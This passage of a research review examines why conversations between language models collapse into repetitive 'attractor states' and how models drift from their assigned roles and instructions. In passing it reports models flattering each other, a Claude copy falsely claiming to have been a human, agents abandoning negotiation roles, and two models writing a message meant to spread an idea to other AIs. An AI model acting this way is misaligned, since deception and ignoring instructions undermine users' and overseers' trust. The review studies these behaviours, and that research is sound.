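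Part of the pull could also be an artefact of the method. Suppose $A$'s endings fall at random three units above or below its centre, while $B$ always ends four units to the right of that centre. If researchers record one ending of $A$ in self-play and another in a mixed debate, the average pull is 0.36 even when $B$ has no influence. Ko and Geiping estimated a chance baseline for sideways movement, but not for the pull.

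Contraction, which measures how much closer two models end up than they would in self-play, doesn't have this problem. If their endings are 10 units apart in self-play and 7.6 units apart in a mixed debate, contraction is 24%. Contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 pairings, so most of the distance remained. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play.

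The content of the messages is more direct evidence of influence. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated every message for traits such as flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for meta-commentary when it debated itself, and the next-highest model scored 0.116. Models scored 0.151 higher on average when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves. In a debate about phones in schools, for example, Haiku asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and began to analyse the discussion too.

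Flattery spread in a similar way. Gemini Flash Lite opened a debate about school uniforms with mild appreciation, GPT-4o mini returned it, and the two ended up praising each other's commitment in nearly identical sentences. We would expect this if models copy each other's manner. But one model has to introduce a habit before the other can copy it, and Haiku introduced a different habit from Gemini. It may well be that a model's own leaning introduces the habit and copying then spreads it.

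In the debates, different models also drifted the same way, towards warm agreement in a smaller vocabulary, but at very different rates. Between the first and last turns, average agreement across the conversations rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Overlap in wording between consecutive turns reached 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

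These were short, structured debates, mostly between small or inexpensive models, so they say little about conversations with no subject at all.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Different models can fall into the same pattern when they repeatedly paraphrase their own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing on eight models, starting from 1,000 English sentences, and repeated the test with Chinese sentences and longer passages. Although the number of possible paraphrases is huge, the models soon began to alternate between two versions.

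In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrote a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and is a safeguard again in round 9. The rest of the sentence alternated in much the same way.

Wang and colleagues measured this with a periodicity score:

$$\tau = 1-\frac{d(T_1,T_3)+d(T_2,T_4)+\dots+d(T_{M-2},T_M)}{M-2}$$

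Here $T_i$ is the $i$-th of $M$ versions, and $d$ is the share of characters that must change to turn one version into another. $\tau$ is 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 0.86. For comparison, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which would be a score of 0.32.

Each request contained only the latest version, so copying from a long context can't explain the cycle. The model returned to the earlier wording without seeing it. Wang and colleagues argue that models favour certain wordings, and that paraphrasing makes it easy to return to an earlier version, since any text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. The probabilities are consistent with this, as each new version became more predictable from the one before it, and the earlier version became nearly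 as easy to recover from the later one.

The instruction determines the length of the cycle. A paraphrase has to change the text, so the process can't settle on one wording and instead alternates between two. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a text that differed from both that and the current one, it cycled through three versions.

The cycle persisted when GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B took turns paraphrasing. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama as the rounds went on. Wang and colleagues conclude that several models move towards a shared statistical optimum, which would be evidence that the ending does not depend on the model.

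That shared optimum is narrow because the original text fixes the meaning and so keeps all the models near the same place. A sentence about something else leads to a different cycle, whereas bliss came up whatever the copies had been discussing. The finding supports the idea that models narrow in a similar way, but it provides little evidence about which theme a model would settle on if the text didn't set one.

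The selection rule also contributed to the cycle. At each step, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. Choosing one at random instead weakened the cycle. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Prompting for more grammatical variety reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have a wider range.

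### A thousand rounds without a topic

Much longer conversations also seem to lose variety. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of a model in a shared environment with no topic, goal or assigned role, and let them interact for 1,000 rounds. They ran the experiment three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The copies could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from a memory, but received nothing new from outside.

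The researchers divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and calculated an embedding for each block. They mainly measured the cosine distance between each block and the first block of the same run, which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Over the last 500 rounds, this distance averaged only 0.192. The conversations moved a little way from their starting point and then got no further from it, although new words kept appearing.

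This does not in itself show that the content narrowed, because a conversation could stay at the same distance from its opening and still explore many ideas around it. The Vendi score tests for narrowing more directly. It estimates how many distinct meanings a set of remarks contains, so ten identical remarks score 1 and ten unrelated remarks score 10. Kong and colleagues divide the score by the number of remarks. This adjusted score fell by 0.020 between the early and late phases (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038), a small decline that is probably real.

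Kong and colleagues took six open discussions from Reddit and had models continue the same topics for the same number of tokens. The human discussions scored 0.313 higher on the Vendi measure of diversity. Reddit threads draw in people with different lives who have read different things that day, a source of variety that a closed conversation between models lacks.

The team then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored coherent variety. They changed the prompts, the memory and the number of copies, mixed three models, used versions with weaker safety training, and injected random disturbances every 30 rounds. Reducing one model's tendency to agree by 58% did not help either, which counts against the idea that conversations narrow mainly because models are too agreeable. Narrowing also does not require a partner, since a single model reading its own output levelled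 off similarly.

Two of the failures show that these measures can mislead. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 expanded Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, while the output's distance from the first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text sampled at that temperature tends to be nonsense, and embeddings probably don't distinguish well between different stretches of nonsense. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity increased the distance between runs, but only because each run got stuck repeating different gibberish.

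Kong and colleagues suggest copying as a mechanism. They replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined its induction heads, which copy earlier patterns. In 759 cases where a word had several earlier continuations, the model ranked the most common one first 61% of the time. The heads also retrieved such continuations slightly more strongly later in the conversations.

Their other evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Of the words in the most frequent tenth of the early text, 92% were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17% of those in the rarest tenth. Common words last longer than rare ones in any text, so this gap would appear even if the conversation were not narrowing.

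### Telling the models apart after a thousand rounds

The models became easier to tell apart as these conversations went on, the opposite of what we would expect if they all narrowed towards the same place. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the five models from their embeddings in runs of 200 rounds, then tested it on separate runs of 1,000 rounds. It was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy rose from 93.0% in the first 200 rounds to 99.0% in the last 200.

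This rules out a single shared ending, but it doesn't show that models acquire their differences along the way. They were already easy to recognise at the start, and the average probability the classifier assigned to the correct model did not rise reliably. The classifier may have been detecting a writing style that stayed the same throughout.

The direction of movement is better evidence. Kong and colleagues compared the first and last 30 rounds of conversations from four models on scales built from pairs of opposite words. All four moved from stating things towards asking questions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism. Luna became more detached, and the other three became warmer. The scales are crude and there were few runs, but copying alone doesn't explain why the models moved in opposite directions from the same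 prompt.

Separate runs of the same model also ended in different places. At a temperature of 0, runs of Phi-4 were 0.45 apart on average, three times as far as each run moved from its own first block. A run's early rounds seem to have influenced where it stayed. Ko and Geiping also cite a February 2026 survey in which DeepSeek-V3's conversations fell into several distinct clusters that were predictable from the input. A model may therefore have a few likely endings, and the opening may affect which one it reaches.

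The models tested so far generally seem to lose diversity, at least when nothing new enters the context, but what a conversation settles into depends largely on the model. The loss is plausibly caused by copying, together with a preference for probable wordings that appears in paraphrase cycles even when there is no earlier text to copy. Copying does not explain why Claude Haiku keeps returning to discussion of the conversation itself while Nemotron produces slogans. That difference must come from the models themselves, whether from a tendency that repetition amplifies or from a character that emerges once the assistant persona fades.

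## How training stage, instructions and conversation partner change the outcome

Finished models differ in how their conversations end, but comparing them does not show where in training the differences arise. Comparing saved versions of one model from successive training stages can help locate them. If a strange conversation returns a model to base-model behaviour, all versions built on the same base model should end in much the same way, however much post-training they have had. If post-training creates a tendency that repetition then magnifies, the ending should appear at some stage of post-training or change between stages. An attractor, a pattern that conversations rarely leave, should also survive a new instruction, and perhaps a new topic or partner.

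### Thirty turns between helpful assistants

Most of the evidence comes from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a survey posted on LessWrong in February 2026. Its author did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. In the survey, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns. Both had the system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of the context) "You are a helpful assistant." The author used five seed prompts, such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely."

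Copies of GPT-5.2 talking to each other built systems. In one conversation, they drafted a career-planning template called a "Growth Contract" and reached version 3.1. Each copy kept asking the other for its job details, until one pointed out that it had no job. The other then picked engineering and proposed several projects. Both stayed in the assistant character, which fits poorly with the view that the context moves a model out of that character. Grok 4.1 Fast descended into word salad, with invented words like "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS". Other models gradually fell silent. One pair's messages shrank from paragraphs to sentences, then to single words and punctuation, and ended with "[Rest.]" and "[Complete.]".

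The author found each model's ending roughly consistent across the five prompts, but all five make nearly the same request, which weakens this as evidence of an attractor. A plainer opening has produced similar behaviour at least once. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal online post, describes connecting two Claudes with only the words "Hello there." They argued about which was the real Claude or greeted a human operator whose presence they had inferred, and they also got stuck saying goodbye.

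Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the other models. In one conversation, a copy said it had no secret inner life, and its partner asked why it was denying something nobody had raised. Some turns later, they agreed that the conversation had reached a natural end, and they exchanged blank messages. Then one remarked that the silence was just another loop, the other joked about it, and they said goodbye again.

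A reader doubted that these Claude runs used the stated system prompt. The copies seemed to know immediately that they were two AI instances, and the published code contained an alternative prompt that the author had switched off. When the author later continued one transcript, Claude wrote that the set-up had "described it as a conversation between two AI instances". Claude could have made that up, but the statement supports the reader's suspicion. If the suspicion is right, Claude's results are not strictly comparable with the rest, because knowing that the partner is an AI may suggest what to talk about.

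In the same transcript, one copy may have briefly returned to base-model behaviour. It began its message with the marker that opens the user's turn, declared the conversation finished and claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. The reader thought the word "complete" in the preceding text had led the model to simply continue the document. When the author asked whether it had been human, the copy said yes, but when pressed to answer directly, it said it was Claude. The author had seen this only once.

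### OLMo at successive stages of training

The survey's author suspected that models in these conversations return to "base model mode" and produce repeated patterns and gibberish. To test this, the author ran the same experiment on several published checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which are copies saved at different points in training.

Early in supervised fine-tuning, at step 1000, the model repeated short fragments. It listed the ways it could help and added a growing chain of postscripts, such as "(P.P.P.P.P.S. No pressure!)", until both copies were sending identical messages. By step 6000 it was repeating whole paragraphs, and all five conversations had become exact two-message cycles. At the fine-tuning stage, the separate Instruct version, which answers without reasoning first, produced only empty assistant phrases. One copy would say that as an AI it had no personal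 desires, and the other would thank it for its understanding.

Preference training made the conversations more varied. The Instruct copies wrote programming tutorials, planned a festival about artificial general intelligence and told a fantasy story with a plot that moved forward. Early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, the conversations were even richer and covered physics, gene editing and the light organs of the vampire squid. By step 2300, four of the five conversations had turned into what the author calls "pure zen", with lines such as "(I listen. I wait. I am.)" between leaf emoji.

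Four of the five conversations ended this way, but the sample is small. If each conversation has the same chance of doing so, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 28% to over 99%. The author also concluded that the finished OLMo models have no clear attractor state, because the models discussed varied topics and only some of their conversations ended in farewell loops. In those loops, the models reworded their farewells each time but kept the same structure and sentiment, wishing the partner calm tides and guiding stars.

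One reader tried to put numbers on the repetition by calculating compression ratios for the survey's transcript files. Higher ratios mean more repetition.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | During or after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think, 32B | 17.0–53.7 | 15.9 | 14.6–17.3 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 20.4 | 16.5 | 15.0 |

Fine-tuned checkpoints had the most repetitive files in both generations, which agrees with the author's reading. The compression ratios don't confirm that step 6000 was the worst point, since its three files scored between 23.3 and 40.3, while four files from step 1000 ranged from 17.0 to 53.7. The ratios also don't capture the difference between "rich" and "zen" conversations, because a short file of silences doesn't necessarily compress especially well.

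Other comparisons can mislead because the files differ in size. Files of conversations between two different models scored only 3.2 to 3.8, compared with 11.7 for conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.5 seldom repeated itself verbatim, so its score probably reflects the size and layout of the file as much as the conversation. The gap therefore doesn't show that mixing models makes conversation three times as varied. One Llama file scored 1.2, far below ordinary prose, presumably because it contained almost no text.

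### What is left of the base-model hypothesis

The checkpoints give the hypothesis some support. The model with the least post-training repeated the smallest units, which, as the author noted in a later comment, is much like what base models do. Among the other models in the survey, those the author believed had less post-training also tended to repeat themselves more.

A simple return to base-model behaviour can't explain the rest. If it did, checkpoints with the same base model would have ended alike, but their endings went from postscripts to paragraphs to varied discussion to zen. Looping also didn't decrease steadily as the model moved away from its base. By the author's account, it was most rigid at step 6000 of fine-tuning, after more post-training than at step 1000. The loops also contained offers of help and denials of personal desires, which fine-tuning teaches an assistant to write,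 so the model was repeating its new role rather than forgetting it.

Coherent text alone doesn't rule out a return to base-model behavior. Lu and colleagues found helpful human characters in base models, and the web contains plenty of meditative verse. A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore remains plausible: the tendency to loop comes from pre-training, and post-training determines which words are repeated. The survey can't settle this because it didn't test the model before and after post-training on the same context. The base model is missing from the reader's list of transcript files, and each checkpoint generated its own conversation, so their contexts all differed by turn ten.

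Zen that appears late in reinforcement learning looks more like a tendency that grew during post-training. But it is unclear what reinforcement learning contributed, because its rewards depend largely on checkable answers and presumably never favoured silence. The tendency may have come from earlier stages and appeared only after reinforcement learning changed the balance between the model's behaviours.

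### How training narrows what a model writes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied OLMo much more systematically but measured something slightly different, which was how far the model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. It used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. Ettinger and colleagues released the model in several lines, including Think, which reasons before answering, Instruct, which does not, and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

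| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The same method had different effects depending on the data. Think learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, while Instruct's fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, but it recovered about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, the variety did not come back, so the narrowing was in what the models had learned rather than in the format of their answers.

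Preference training reduced variety here, whereas in the survey it made conversations more varied. The two results are compatible because this one compares separate answers, while the survey measured variety within a conversation. For example, a model that always writes about a healing meadow but keeps developing the plot would produce similar stories without looping in any of them. A recognisable ending requires this kind of similarity between runs, which varied wording can hide. On a story-writing task, the variety of words in the Think model's answers rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

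The loss of variety in post-training could therefore explain why a model favours one theme. But OLMo lost about two thirds of its variety and still had no clear signature in the survey, and Karouzos and colleagues studied separate answers rather than dialogue. Connecting two copies of an RL-Zero model would help test the explanation, because any zen that appeared could not have come from supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

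### Forbidding the usual pattern

The survey tested whether GPT-5.2 would stop building systems if told to, using a prompt with nine prohibitions. These included bans on protocols and frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and discussion of how AI systems think. The prompt ended by asking the copies to talk as a person would.

The conversation began as a discussion of feeling busy but dissatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose a word from each of two lists so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task. The last message was a procedure for starting a piece of writing, with a required concrete noun, a ban on words like "maybe" and instructions for when to save the file and walk away.

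One would expect this of a deep attractor, but the account describes only one such conversation. The instruction did delay the pattern, and it kept version numbers and code out of the system that emerged. Copying might have helped the pattern return, since a list of forbidden things puts their names into the context, but the long delay suggests that copying was not the main cause.

GPT-5.2 fell back into its habits when given only a fixed topic. Asked to talk about climbing, the copies offered each other training plans, then compared gyms' difficulty grades, then drafted scripts for settling arguments about the grades. They ended up repeating "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale." to each other. With the prohibitions added, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs. The copies now spoke as if they climbed, but they analysed every slip as a chain of failures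 from hip to foot to hand. A climber who read the transcripts thought the copies sounded like people who had read a lot about the sport but never tried it.

The two instructions together changed the subject and the role, and no verbatim loop appeared in the excerpts. GPT-5.2 still approached any subject as a mechanism to troubleshoot. If it has an attractor, it may be this habit, which takes the form of system design when the conversation has no other subject.

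Models can also stop following their instructions in ordinary business conversations with each other. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a much larger scale, in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer and a seller of cars, hotel rooms or supplies. It counted how often one side abandoned its role and began to talk like the other. For example, a customer might start promoting the hotel's packages. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal, and began at turn 7.6 on average. A GPT-4o judge identified these cases and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time.

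Telling the model playing the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's success did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the prompt, and more reasoning made almost no difference. Customers lost their role more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues tentatively attribute this to training data that emphasises the business's side. If that is right, the model is slipping back towards a familiar role, as the GPT-5.2 copies did.

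Requiring the model to state its role in every message reduced the rate to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so it is not directly comparable with Gemini's much higher rate. It still suggests that an instruction works better when the model restates it than when it appears once at the start. Each copy in the GPT-5.2 experiment could likewise repeat the prohibitions before it replies. If systems still appeared by turn 22, the case for a deep attractor would be much stronger.

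### Giving the model a user

Having one model play a user should help if the problem is that neither side has a goal. The survey tested this with two models. The Grok playing a user complained about a spreadsheet at work, and its partner explained pivot tables. Several turns later, they were shouting in capitals about fantasy football, beer and a video-game boss. The Claude playing a user kept saying it was leaving, then replying again, and eventually narrated the laptop closing.

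These failures are weaker evidence about conversations with real users than they seem, because an assistant playing a user still behaves much like an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which such simulated users rarely ended a conversation. They found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, and that a model trained to imitate users did best when it started from a base model. Assistant training apparently interferes even when the prompt tells the model to play the user.

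More capable models still have this problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used three detectors to compare simulated users with real ones, and counted a conversation as natural if at least one detector classified the simulated user as real. GPT-5.6 Sol met this standard in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0, a model trained to simulate users. UserLM-2.0 was also rewarded for ending the conversation once it had achieved its goal. Pairing it with Grok or Claude would be a much fairer test of whether a user's goals prevent collapse.

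### Pairing different models

Pairing a model with one from another developer changes the content more clearly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked to Grok 4.1 Fast in the survey, it asked Grok to describe a colour nobody had seen. Grok named it "synchroil", and the two wrote a covenant in its honour, performed a rite and composed a message meant to spread the idea to other AIs. In the published examples, neither model had done this when talking to itself.

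Claude then warned that they were repeating their own outputs and proposed to stop, and Grok agreed. The conversation still shrank to a wave emoji between two black squares. Evidently, noticing the loop was not enough to end it, at least when the set-up kept prompting them for another message. Earlier runs with Claude Opus 4 had shown that an option to end the conversation can change how far it goes.

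One pairing cannot show which model led the other. Ko and Geiping measured this more carefully in debates, where models moved towards their partners by unequal amounts but usually kept much of their own manner. The synchroil conversation is consistent with that, since Claude's focus on inner experience and Grok's tendency to invent physics are both easy to recognise.

Claude still turned to its usual subject, consciousness, when a third participant was added. In a small imitation of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, the Claude agents were discussing it after about 20 turns. The prompts and posts borrowed from Moltbook may have encouraged this, since consciousness is a common topic there.

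### Whether the opening predicts the ending

All these interventions change the context from outside, and the opening conversation might too. In *mapping llm attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a collection of people's chats with various models. After each conversation, Bricknell asked the model to feel into whichever part of the conversation was "most alive right now", then compared the meanings of the answers.

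Four clustering methods each found five groups. One group was sensual and bodily, which is unsurprising since about a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography. The same procedure produced no such group with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Bricknell then trained a simple classifier on half of the conversations to predict the group of the answer, and tested it on the other half. Over 20 random splits, it achieved an average kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

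$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of correct predictions and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If the five groups were equally common, chance would give 20%, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean that about 60% of predictions were right.

The opening therefore predicts the answer moderately well, but the answer is not an end state. DeepSeek-V3 only answered one question after each conversation, and did not write or continue any of them. A reader objected that the question accounts for much of the result, and suggested testing whether the same groups appear with a neutral question, such as a request to describe the model's processing state. The study shows how answers to one question reflect the mood of the preceding text, although Ko and Geiping cite it as a map of attractors. A closer test would use these conversations as openings for self-play and compare the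 groups with the endings 30 or more turns later.

Readers of the MATS survey have informally reported something closer to this for GPT-4o. One reader ran about 30 conversations between copies of the model, starting from slightly different open-ended prompts, and most ended in repetitive bullet points, often about future technology and AI. Another started with a mystical character already established on one side, and the two sides ended up exchanging hymns to stillness. That reader said such characters were hard to produce in a test but reliably led to this ending once present. If so, GPT-4o conversations can end in at least two ways, and the character present at the start influences which one occurs.

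## Whether length, machine authorship or disorder causes the change

By the time two copies of a model are exchanging hymns or emoji, their context is long, machine-written and increasingly repetitive or incoherent. Any of these properties could explain the strange output, but they usually increase together in a conversation between models, so comparing turn 2 with turn 50 cannot separate their effects.

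To tell whether length, machine authorship or disorder causes the change, researchers would need contexts that differ in only one respect. They could give a model each of the contexts below, then ask it the same questions and compare the answers.

| Context | Length | Author | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late model-model transcript | long | machine | disordered |
| Coherent model-written conversation | long | machine | orderly |
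| Human conversation | long | human | orderly |
| Opening of the same human conversation | short | human | orderly |
| Human conversation with its words shuffled | long | human | disordered |

Comparing the two coherent long conversations would isolate the effect of authorship. Comparing the human conversation with a shuffled copy would isolate disorder, and comparing its opening with the whole would isolate length. No published experiment appears to make all three comparisons. The closest existing controls are long dialogues with scripted user messages, histories in which researchers changed the model's earlier answers, and filler text of the same length as a real session.

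Machine authorship is the hardest of the three possible causes to define. A model processes generated and typed tokens the same way, so authorship can affect it only through the style of the text or the chat template's turn markers. A clean test would vary style and turn markers separately, for example by putting human-written replies in the assistant's turns.

### Drift within eight rounds

An early measurement of drift had all of these confounds. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk for eight rounds, each with a different standing instruction, such as to reply in French or to be full of joy. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. For the French instruction, a program scored how French the answer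 was.

Across 200 pairs of instructions, the copies followed their own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, although they saw only the partner's messages and not the instruction itself. Copying the partner's manner explains this second effect, but length alone does not.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its instruction. For a single attention head, they measured

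$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the instruction and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives at step $t$. In one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, $\pi(t)$ dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which they call attention decay. Within a turn, it hardly changed.

That plateau counts against the simplest length explanation, in which attention is spread evenly over the context. A 100-token instruction in a 400-token context would then receive 25% of the attention at the start of a reply and 12.5% after another 400 tokens. The drop between turns suggests that a new message from the other participant matters more than the number of tokens.

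Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between attention decay and drift. They also increased the model's attention to the instruction as it wrote, which balanced instruction-following and general performance better than two other remedies did. But extra attention to the instruction might help even if something other than attention decay caused the drift.

### A hundred rounds without a second model

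Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, object that studies of this kind confuse the effects of a dialogue's length with those of two models interacting. They removed the second model by fixing the user's messages in advance. Some dialogues used interview questions written by GPT-4o, and others used requests that real people had sent to chatbots. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and also answered without a character.

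The models gradually fell out of character, and their answers became more like their ordinary ones. At the start, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused. The number of word patterns that distinguished answers in character from ordinary ones fell by 41%. Larger models drifted less, though the drift was still measurable in the largest.

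Here the models drifted towards the assistant character, the opposite of what happened in the Claude Opus 4 conversations. This fits the view that a model infers its character from the context, since a hundred practical requests are good evidence that the speaker is an assistant. The content of a long conversation matters as well as its length, since characters faded faster with practical requests than with interview questions even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens.

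Length alone probably makes models perform worse. In the dialogues with practical requests, even models without a character followed instructions less well in later rounds. Hong, Troynikov and Huber found in *Context Rot* that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. But giving less accurate answers is very different from exchanging emoji.

The scripted dialogues are only a partly human control, because the model's replies stayed in the context. The longest dialogue from each model had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and since the questions quoted in the study are about a sentence long, the model must have written most of that text. The models still returned to their default behaviour instead of collapsing. A long context that is mostly a model's own orderly text is apparently not enough to cause collapse, at least while the user keeps asking new questions.

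### Whether drift keeps growing

Drift might also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stable reference:

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t$ is the tested model's probability for token $y$ at turn $t$ and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. The divergence $D_t$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. In one task, the models kept rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed them towards a chattier style. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline.

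Over roughly ten turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium with a force that pulls the model back, and fit the equation

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

whose equilibrium is $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, which puts the equilibrium at 14.8.

However, when $b$ is −1, the equation reduces to $D_{t+1}=a$, so the next value does not depend on the current one. Independent random fluctuations around a fixed average would give the same slope, even if nothing pulled the model back. In one condition with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which would make any deviation from the equilibrium change sign and grow by 44% each turn. The data are good evidence that drift did not accumulate in these short runs, but they only weakly support a restoring force and can't show what would happen after 100 turns.

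Dongre and colleagues also restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of the replies rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, reminders had a mixed effect, and the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, to 15.7.

### Real coding sessions compared with filler

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, controlled for length by asking the same questions in real coding sessions and after filler text of equal length. They used three sessions in which people had worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for thousands of turns. At various points they copied the conversation, asked a question in the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session.

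A Claude model scored the answers from 0 (an unhedged personal claim) to 3 (a typical assistant's answer that it has no personal preferences). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the session. It was at least 0.3 for 17 of 23 models and reached 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested.

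The two contexts were equally long, so length can't explain the gap. A closer look at four Claude models also showed that the gap appeared early.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 25 | Turn 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

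In the models that drifted, most of the change had happened by turn 25. This looks more like a quick response to the session's tone or content than a gradual loss of character.

The session ran for 9,643 turns, but each test context held only about 30,000 characters, so the study provides limited evidence about extreme length. It also asked these questions after only two kinds of context. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session, so it may normally state preferences freely, or both contexts may have changed its behavior. Asking the questions with no earlier context would have settled this.

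Ding and colleagues then tested whether a single reminder could undo the drift. The reminder, about 80 tokens long, stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included a one-line answer to a simple request. Scores rose to nearly 3 for almost every model. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect had not weakened after 20 more turns, the longest interval tested.

But the reminder did more than restore the model's usual manner. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1.47 after filler but 3 after the reminder, and Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, rose to 2.77. Telling a model that it has no preferences also nearly gives away the answer to a question about its favourite language. Still, the result shows that a short, recent instruction can outweigh a long context. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the latest message largely determined a model's position on the Assistant Axis. The same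 reminder would be easy to try once two copies of a model have started exchanging emoji.

But the two studies may not be measuring the same drift. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of that axis, its internal activity recovered but its answers did not become more assistant-like.

### A model's own mistakes

The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues separates the effects of length and content especially clearly. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to the total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that histories of the same length had different error rates.

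An answer counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a planted error changed the total in the history from 40 to 47, and the next word was worth 5, the correct answer was 52.

When the history contained no errors, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Smaller models lost accuracy, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained nearly perfect. When the history contained errors that appeared to be the models' own, the large models became less accurate too.

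Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the context in the most likely way, since a long record of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. They also compare the effect to drifting towards a personality that makes errors. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

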